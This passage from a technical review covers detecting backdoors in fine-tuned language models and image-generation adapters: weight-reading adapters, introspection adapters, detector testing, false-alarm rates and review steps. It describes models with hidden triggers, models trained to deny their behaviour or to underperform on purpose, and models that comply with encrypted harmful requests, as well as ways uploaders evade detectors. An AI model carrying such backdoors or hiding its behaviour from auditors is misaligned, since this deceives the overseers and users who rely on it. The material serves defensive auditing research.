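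### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to ask the fine-tuned model what it learned. Models usually answer badly, so *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces diff interpretation tuning (DIT), which trains an extra LoRA adapter that improves the answers.

They first fine-tune many copies of a base model, M₁ to M_n, each with a known change. They then train one adapter, A, that works with all of them. Given a question q and the correct description yᵢ of the change in Mᵢ, training minimises

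Loss(A) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A loaded)

A defender loads the finished adapter into a new suspect model and asks the model the same question. The defender therefore has to run the model, but doesn't need the trigger or any of the model's training data.

In the backdoor experiment, each model had a hidden topic, such as the NBA, which it mentioned only when the prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. Goel and colleagues trained the reader on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The next table gives the average grades for Qwen3-4B, including tests that used an invisible character as the trigger, which was absent from the reader's training data.

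| Method | Code at the start | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question without DIT | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Guess from answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

DIT did about as well as a questioner who knew the trigger code and put it before all 20 questions. The hidden behaviour can evidently be recovered without the trigger, and DIT doesn't depend on one kind of trigger.

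Goel and colleagues trained new readers to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic. For each of five base models, these readers got none of 100 right. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries, so the readers may have learned nothing about the trigger.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle. They give the example of a short program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may print "yes", but working out the required input could be practically impossible. They acknowledge that this explanation is partly speculation.

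Khilar's results show that fine-tuning doesn't always hide a trigger this thoroughly, but the two experiments used different kinds of triggers. "Quartz ledger:" contains distinctive words, while a code like "432" consists of digits that also appear in incorrect codes. If the tokenizer splits the code into single digits, the backdoor depends on their combination, which a ranking of single tokens could easily miss. Khilar's scan would also discard the digits because it returns only words. Running both methods on the same models would show whether the weights contain the code in a form that DIT can't use.

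DIT also failed to describe changes of a kind it wasn't trained on. Goel and colleagues built a second reader that summarised news stories a model had learned, and its average grade was 4.22. On the hidden-topic models, its grade was 1.22, almost the same as the grade without a reader.

### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this narrowness by training on a larger model and more varied changes. Most experiments use Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models include 100 with backdoors and others with odd habits, harmful roles or decision rules. A second training stage trains the reader to produce accurate descriptions rather than invented ones.

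The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained to deny their behaviour when asked. Some behaviours are general, such as excessive deference, and others depend on who is talking to the model. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was correct.

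A closer test of hidden triggers used nine models that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were encrypted. With five guesses per run, the method identified the compliance in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. None of the guesses mentioned the encryption. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the cipher names appeared only in the users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models never learned to produce them.

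An introspection adapter may do better with triggers that are easy to put into words. Its training descriptions sometimes included the condition as well as the behaviour, for example "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". However, the main results don't include a separate score for the condition, so there is no success rate for naming triggers to compare with DIT's zero.

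Invented answers are still common. When a model has none of the behaviours in the reader's training set, the reader still tends to report one of them. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the reader reported underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models trained to underperform, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that were not. An auditor would have to confirm each report another way, such as by checking whether the model behaves as described.

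### Carrying the token ranking over to image models

Token rankings transfer well to image models because these models also turn a prompt into token vectors. TokenScanner has shown this for Stable Diffusion. Every cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion receives the same text vectors, so the scan can skip Khilar's layer-by-layer recording.

Khilar's standardisation might improve such a scan, because some tokens may respond strongly in most image adapters due to the base model's structure. A platform could correct for this with the reference adapters it already holds. The gain might be small, since TokenScanner already ranks a true trigger token first in most backdoored adapters. Standardisation also would not remove an adapter's advertised subject from the list. If the reference adapters have nothing to do with cars, for example, "car" would stand out in a car adapter just as a trigger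 would.

The vectors recorded from the base model could be more useful for FLUX, where a token's vector depends on the unfinished picture. A defender could run the base model on each token with several samples of starting noise and store the average vector at every layer. The scan would then multiply these averages by the adapter's weight changes, without running the adapter. Recording the vectors would take a lot of compute for a large model, but the defender would only have to do it once. How well the averages work would depend on how much the vectors vary from one picture to another, which nobody has measured for this purpose.

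A backdoor in the text encoder is even closer to the language-model case. CLIP's text encoder is a small transformer, so a defender could apply Khilar's scan to it with few changes. TokenScanner already covers these backdoors by running the altered encoder. Running the encoder doesn't generate any images, so avoiding that step would bring little practical benefit.

### Why verbal self-report does not carry over

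DIT and introspection adapters need a model that can answer questions in text. Given the prompt "What topic were you trained on?", Stable Diffusion generates an image. Neither its text encoder nor its image network can generate sentences, and a small adapter is unlikely to add that ability.

Experiments by Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the method depends heavily on abilities the language model already has. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a very small reader, with a rank of 1 and confined to a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the full reader's performance. The researchers conclude that the reader mainly brings out information the model can already access. Reports also improved with model size, with accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour rising from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

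The nearest equivalent for an image model would be a reader adapter that makes the model generate images of what it has learned, whatever the prompt. Researchers could train one on many image adapters with known subjects, as Goel and colleagues did with topics. It might reveal a payload without the trigger, but only by generating it, so it couldn't be used when the payload is illegal content.

A separate language model could instead read the image adapter and describe it, but no one seems to have published such a reader. *Adapters as Data* (2026) compresses image adapters into a shared code using only their weights, but the result is a list of numbers, not a description. Han and colleagues' W2T predicts named attributes, but only from a fixed list. Researchers could use W2T's labelled celebrity adapters to train a reader that answers in sentences.

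The closest equivalent to a verbal weight reader for image models uses activations during generation. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, connected Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to an eight-billion-parameter language model and trained this reader on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated images. It takes the activations at one denoising step and answers questions about the final image. At step 6 of 28, it could give details that were still blurred or invisible in the unfinished image, and it was more accurate than a larger vision-language model given that unfinished image.

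This reader could help an auditor who already has a candidate trigger from a token scan. The auditor could run a few denoising steps with the trigger in the prompt and ask the reader what the finished picture would show, without generating it. With an ordinary prompt, the reader would probably describe an innocent picture. Yamamoto and colleagues trained the reader on only one base model and did not test it on backdoored models. An adapter might change the activations enough to make the reader's answers unreliable. It is also unclear whether running a few denoising steps legally counts as generating an image.

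## How detectors are tested and what a positive result is worth

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop detectors for backdoors in trained neural networks. The programme covered image classifiers, language models and several other kinds of network, though not image generators. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how it tested the detectors. Teams developed their methods on public models and submitted the software to the US standards agency NIST, which ran it on secret models, using machines without a network connection. If the teams had received the secret models, they could have solved some cases by hand, and the scores would not have shown how well the software worked on its own. NIST also ran the submissions on the public models, to see how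 much worse each detector did on the secret ones.

Few detectors are tested strictly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists these flaws in testing: weak assumptions about attackers, toy datasets, triggers that never vary, and a lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. For image adapters, the team that designs a detector usually also chooses the clean adapters and trains the backdoored ones used to test it.

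### Keeping the test separate from the detector

A test should count adapters, not prompts, because a thousand prompts for one backdoored adapter still provide only one example of a backdoor. Even a large set of adapters may contain few different triggers. For example, when Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on VillanDiffusion and the two versions of Rickrolling, they combined five triggers with 24 payloads to make 120 adapters per setting. TokenScanner recovered the trigger from all 240 Rickrolling adapters, but those adapters contained at most ten different triggers.

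Shared triggers may also explain why TokenScanner missed 24 of the 120 VillanDiffusion adapters. The adapters use five triggers, each shared by 24 adapters. TokenScanner may have missed every adapter with one of the triggers and caught all the others, but Liu and Zhang do not break the result down by trigger. If that is what happened, TokenScanner in effect detected four triggers out of five, and the 95% range for its true detection rate is about 28% to 99%. Treating the 120 adapters as independent gives a much narrower range of 72% to 86%.

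Researchers should also fix a detector's threshold before they see any test results. Liu and Zhang did this, using 200 reference adapters. However, they seem to have compared other settings on the same adapters that produced their main result. TokenScanner compares the five highest token scores with the 20 highest, and its true positive rate is 96.55%. The rate falls to 92.62% with the top three and 12 scores, and to 94.64% with the top eight and 32. The true positive rate may therefore be a few points lower on adapters that were not used to choose these settings.

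A detector should be tested on some kinds of trigger and payload that played no part in its development. TokenScanner does not learn from backdoored adapters, but Liu and Zhang demonstrated the effect behind it using an example of each attack that they later tested. Its high scores are evidence that the scan works on those attacks, but we know less about how it would do on others. The scan already needed a different setting for the trigger "pass=9071" on newer image models. TrojAI's teams had similar trouble on a larger scale. According to Reese and colleagues, a technique that worked on one type of network often failed on another, and adapting it took significant work.

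### Public adapters and matched controls

TokenScanner flagged 10.95% of 840 public adapters but none of the matched controls, which are clean adapters trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones. A sound test needs both public adapters and matched controls because they rule out different mistakes.

If researchers trained every backdoored adapter for 10,000 steps, while hobbyists trained most of the public ones for 2,000, a detector that measured only training length would separate the two groups well without detecting any backdoors. It would also flag the matched controls, since they had the same long training. Liu and Zhang trained 120 controls for each of six settings, leaving out the secret-keyword version of PoisonLoRA because its backdoors do not come from a training run that a control could copy. TokenScanner flagged none of these controls, which is good evidence that it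 does not simply recognise the training settings.

The 0% false-alarm rate was measured on matched controls, so a platform cannot use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Matched controls are as uniform as the backdoored adapters they copy, whereas public adapters come from many makers with different subjects, captions and software. Some of these have one strong activation word, which can produce the same sharp peak as a trigger. If Liu and Zhang had tested only matched controls, they could have claimed that their detector had no false alarms. Even for adapters like the controls, zero flags out of 120 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5% in each setting.

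Liu and Zhang picked popular adapters for the public group, and these may differ from the new and obscure files that a platform most needs to check. They also assumed that all the adapters in the group were clean. If one in 500 had a backdoor, the group would contain one or two backdoored adapters, too few to change the false positive rate much.

Public adapters that change only the text encoder are scarce, so Liu and Zhang trained 60 of their own to set the threshold for that type. The 10.95% is therefore probably of little use for estimating false alarms on text-encoder adapters.

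False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI. Many came from models that were bad at recognising some category, which from the outside looks much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by accident when it learns a shortcut from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass. The equivalent in an image adapter might be a sofa that appears whenever the prompt mentions a dog, because all the training photographs showed the dog on that sofa. A detector could reasonably flag this adapter, although nobody meant to hide anything in it.

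### What people upload

Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image-generation adapters on a large hosting platform and identified the base model for 98.1% of them. Of those, 68.7% were for FLUX, 18.5% for SDXL and only 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on which researchers have done most of their testing. A detector that works only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore leave nearly all of this platform's adapters unchecked. The survey counts files, so it does not show which adapters people use most, and other platforms may have a different mix.

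Of the 92.4% of adapters in the survey whose changed layers could be identified, 20.5% changed only feed-forward and projection layers. A detector that examines only attention keys and values would have nothing to measure in these files, even if it supported their base model. Feed-forward and projection layers may work just as well for payload detection. In a small test by Africa and colleagues with 120 adapters and four kinds of subject, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.998 using either these layers or cross-attention.

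The training software had stored a detailed record in each of 13,224 adapter files. Africa and colleagues searched these records for features that published backdoor methods also use.

| Feature in the training record | Share of 13,224 adapters |
|---|---|
| Text encoder trained | 49.5% |
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word on a minority of the images | 1.9% |
| Regularisation images | 1.6% |
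| Rare trigger word and regularisation images | 0.2% (22 adapters) |

The 22 adapters in the last row can't all be counted as backdoored, because ordinary DreamBooth training also uses a rare word and regularisation images. The two features also don't seem to occur together more often than chance would predict. If they were unrelated, we would expect about 26 adapters (12.4% × 1.6% × 13,224) to have both, slightly more than the survey found.

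The true number of backdoors could also be higher than 22. A backdoor triggered by "cool" or "high-quality" would not count as having a rare trigger word, and an uploader can edit or delete the record. Almost four-fifths of the surveyed adapters had no detailed record. Africa and colleagues conclude only that this openly recorded form of backdooring is rare in their sample.

### How many flags would be right

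Half of the adapters in Liu and Zhang's main test had a backdoor, as did about half of TrojAI's 19,264 models. Balanced sets measure both error rates efficiently, but they make a positive result look more reliable than it would be on a platform where backdoors are rarer. In Liu and Zhang's test, TokenScanner flagged 903 adapters, of which 811 (90%) had a backdoor.

Suppose a platform scans 10,000 adapters and one in 500 has a backdoor, a rate assumed for this example because nobody knows the real one. The platform then has 20 backdoored adapters and 9,980 clean ones. Liu and Zhang also report results for a stricter threshold, at the 95th percentile of the reference adapters instead of the 90th.

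| | Default threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 96.55% | 84.29% |
| False positive rate | 10.95% | 5.24% |
| Backdoored adapters flagged, out of 20 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| Clean adapters flagged, out of 9,980 | 1,093 | 523 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.7% | 3.1% |

The scan flags about 19 of the 20 backdoored adapters at the default threshold, but more than 98% of its flags are wrong. The stricter threshold almost doubles the share of correct flags but still leaves about 31 false alarms for every backdoor.

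The same calculation works for any proportion of backdoors:

odds after a flag = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

With the default threshold, a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 96.55 / 10.95 = 8.8. With the stricter threshold, it multiplies them by 16. If one adapter in 50 had a backdoor, 15% of flags at the default threshold would be correct, compared with 0.2% if one in 5,000 did.

The scan is still useful as a first step. It narrows 10,000 adapters to about 1,110 and misses fewer than one of the 20 backdoors on average. An unflagged adapter has about a one in 13,000 chance of containing a backdoor, down from one in 500 before the scan. These figures assume that real backdoors resemble the ones in the test.

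The better threshold depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. The default threshold finds two or three more backdoors than the stricter one but adds about 570 false alarms, or roughly 230 extra checks for each extra backdoor. The number of prompt templates also affects the results. With one template instead of four, TokenScanner had a true positive rate of 95.00% and a false positive rate of 8.21%. On our platform, that would avoid about 270 false alarms but miss, on average, about a third of a backdoor more, though the difference in false positives may partly be chance. With no template, the true positive rate fell to 58.57%.

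For half of a detector's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.2%. Current tests are too small to demonstrate such a rate. A detector that flagged none of 840 clean adapters could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.36%. A reference set of 200 adapters is also too small to set the threshold, because 0.2% of 200 is less than one adapter. Platforms could test detectors and set thresholds much better than academic researchers, because they already hold tens of thousands of files.

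### From a flag to a finding

After a flag from TokenScanner, the reviewer sets aside the high-ranked tokens that the download page explains. The remaining ones are candidate triggers.

To find out what a candidate word does, the reviewer generates images with and without it in the prompt, using the base model both alone and with the adapter. All four combinations should start from the same sets of random noise, as in the image checks of Qiu and colleagues. The following invented counts are for the candidate "cool", with ten images per combination.

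| Prompt | Images of a cat, with the adapter | Images of a cat, base model alone |
|---|---|---|
| "a cool car" | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "a car" | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Here, cats appear only when the adapter is used and the prompt contains "cool", as we would expect from a backdoor. If the adapter also drew cats for "a car", its fault would not depend on "cool". If the base model drew cats for "a cool car", the cause would be how the base model processes the phrase.

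The base model matters more when the suspected payload is a style. Suppose that "vintage" gives brownish pictures in 8 of 10 cases with the adapter, compared with 1 of 10 without the word. That looks suspicious until the reviewer finds that the base model goes from 1 to 7. We can subtract the base model's change from the adapter's:

(0.8 − 0.1) − (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.1

The same calculation for "cool" gives 0.9. The adapter therefore adds little to the ordinary meaning of "vintage" but completely changes the effect of "cool".

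Using several sets of noise also protects against coincidences, which become common when a platform checks many adapters. If an unrequested object appears by chance in 5% of ordinary images, the probability that it appears in at least three of five is only about 0.1%. But checking 1,093 clean adapters with five candidates each requires 5,465 tests, so about six would be positive by chance. Requiring the object in four of five images lowers the expected number to 0.2. Repeating any positive test with new noise is an extra check that takes little compute.

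The reviewer next replaces "cool" with near-synonyms and a few unrelated words. Words close in meaning to a trigger often produce the payload too, so getting cats from "a stylish car" would not be evidence against a backdoor. If "a red car" and "a wet car" also produce cats, the backdoor may respond to any adjective before "car" rather than only "cool".

The last step is to identify the payload by trying the trigger in more prompts. For example, a cat might replace only cars, or it might appear in every picture. The reviewer should also check whether the maker has disclosed the behaviour. A useful finding includes the candidate word, the number of images with the payload in each combination, and what the maker tells users on the download page. The reviewer should not claim that the maker acted maliciously, because an accidental association can produce the same counts.

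Checking about 1,110 flagged adapters at 80 images each means generating about 89,000 images. If each adapter takes three minutes, one graphics card needs 56 hours. Software can sort the images by similarity, but a person still has to look at the suspicious ones.

### When the images would be illegal

If the payload might be child sexual abuse material, an ordinary reviewer has to stop before generating anything. Africa and colleagues' payload classifier can then provide a second piece of evidence, and so can Gaussian probing if the law permits running the model at all. For a backdoor in the text encoder, the reviewer can also compare the candidate trigger's text vector with those of ordinary words.

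Positive results from two tests are much stronger evidence than one if the tests make different mistakes. Suppose a second test flags 90% of backdoored adapters and 5% of clean ones, even among those TokenScanner has already flagged. A positive result from the second test multiplies the odds of a backdoor by another 18, raising the probability from 1.7% to about 24%. The gain would be smaller if both tests tended to flag the same clean adapters, which is possible when both use the same cross-attention matrices.

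A 24% chance justifies further review but does not prove what an adapter generates. Africa and colleagues see weight screening as one part of moderation, alongside a review of the adapter's description and perceptual hashing, which compares images with databases of known illegal material. Hashing can check sample pictures the uploader has posted, but it can't recognise newly generated images. The platform can withhold the file and pass it to an organisation with the legal authority to test it.

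### Changing the weights without changing the network

Even a detector that passes all these tests may depend on accidental features of how a file stores its weights. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing a network's weights in ways that leave its output unchanged. A classifier that responds to what the network does should give the same result before and after the change.

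They used neural fields, small networks that each store a single picture. A field takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness or colour. The simplest type has one hidden layer:

f(x) = v₁ · ReLU(w₁ᵀx + b₁) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂ᵀx + b₂) + … + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying one neuron's w and b by a positive number and dividing its v by the same number leaves f unchanged. For instance, a neuron with w = 1, b = 0 and v = 6 turns an input of 2 into 12, and so does one with w = 4, b = 0 and v = 1.5. Reordering the neurons also leaves f unchanged.

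Cha and colleagues trained several classifiers to recognise which of six shapes a field contains. They then reordered and rescaled the neurons of 120 test fields.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy on the original weights | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% |
| Summary statistics after standardising the scale | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| All weights, in a standard scale and order | 71.7% | 71.7% |
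| The field's output at 81 points | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The first classifier seemed excellent, but it got 87 more fields wrong after a change that didn't alter any of the pictures. Consistent answers aren't enough, since the third classifier gave them but was much less accurate than the second.

Accuracy alone can hide changes in a classifier's answers. Cha and colleagues also tested a published classifier on fields that store 10,000 photographs, after shifting the inputs of the fields' sine functions by whole periods. Shifting by one period changed 7.3% of the answers but lowered accuracy only from 57.8% to 57.6%, because newly right answers offset most of the newly wrong ones. Shifting by three periods changed 22.0% of the answers and lowered accuracy to 54.4%. A classifier that used only the fields' outputs gave the same answers throughout.

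A developer can run a similar audit on a detector for adapters. Many pairs of matrices A and B have the same product BA, so the developer can swap one pair for another in each file, which doesn't change what the adapter does, and then count how many verdicts change. Methods that start from the product, including TokenScanner and the payload classifier of Africa and colleagues, should give the same verdicts apart from rounding errors, but classifiers that receive A and B directly may not.

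We can infer little about adapters from the size of the drop in the shape experiment. Each shape field has only 129 numbers and each photograph field 1,251, whereas a rank-16 adapter can have 32,768 for a single matrix. A field is also a complete network, so anyone can reorder or rescale all its neurons without changing its behaviour. An adapter has to work with a fixed base model, which allows fewer such changes. The effect varied widely even among neural fields. In a separate experiment with a modified photograph classifier, the one-period shift changed 61.6% of the answers instead of 7.3%.

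### Uploaders who know the detector, and adapters loaded together

An uploader who knows how a published detector works can weaken the signal it relies on. *LoRango* (2026) shows that a hidden behaviour can also depend on two adapters loaded together, so checking each file separately does not show that a combination is safe.

Checking every combination in advance is impractical, because 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs. Even at 0.4 seconds per pair, TokenScanner's fastest speed for a single adapter, one graphics card would need more than seven months. An image service could instead check just the combinations its users load. It would still need a detector that works on combinations, and Liu and Zhang tested theirs on single adapters.
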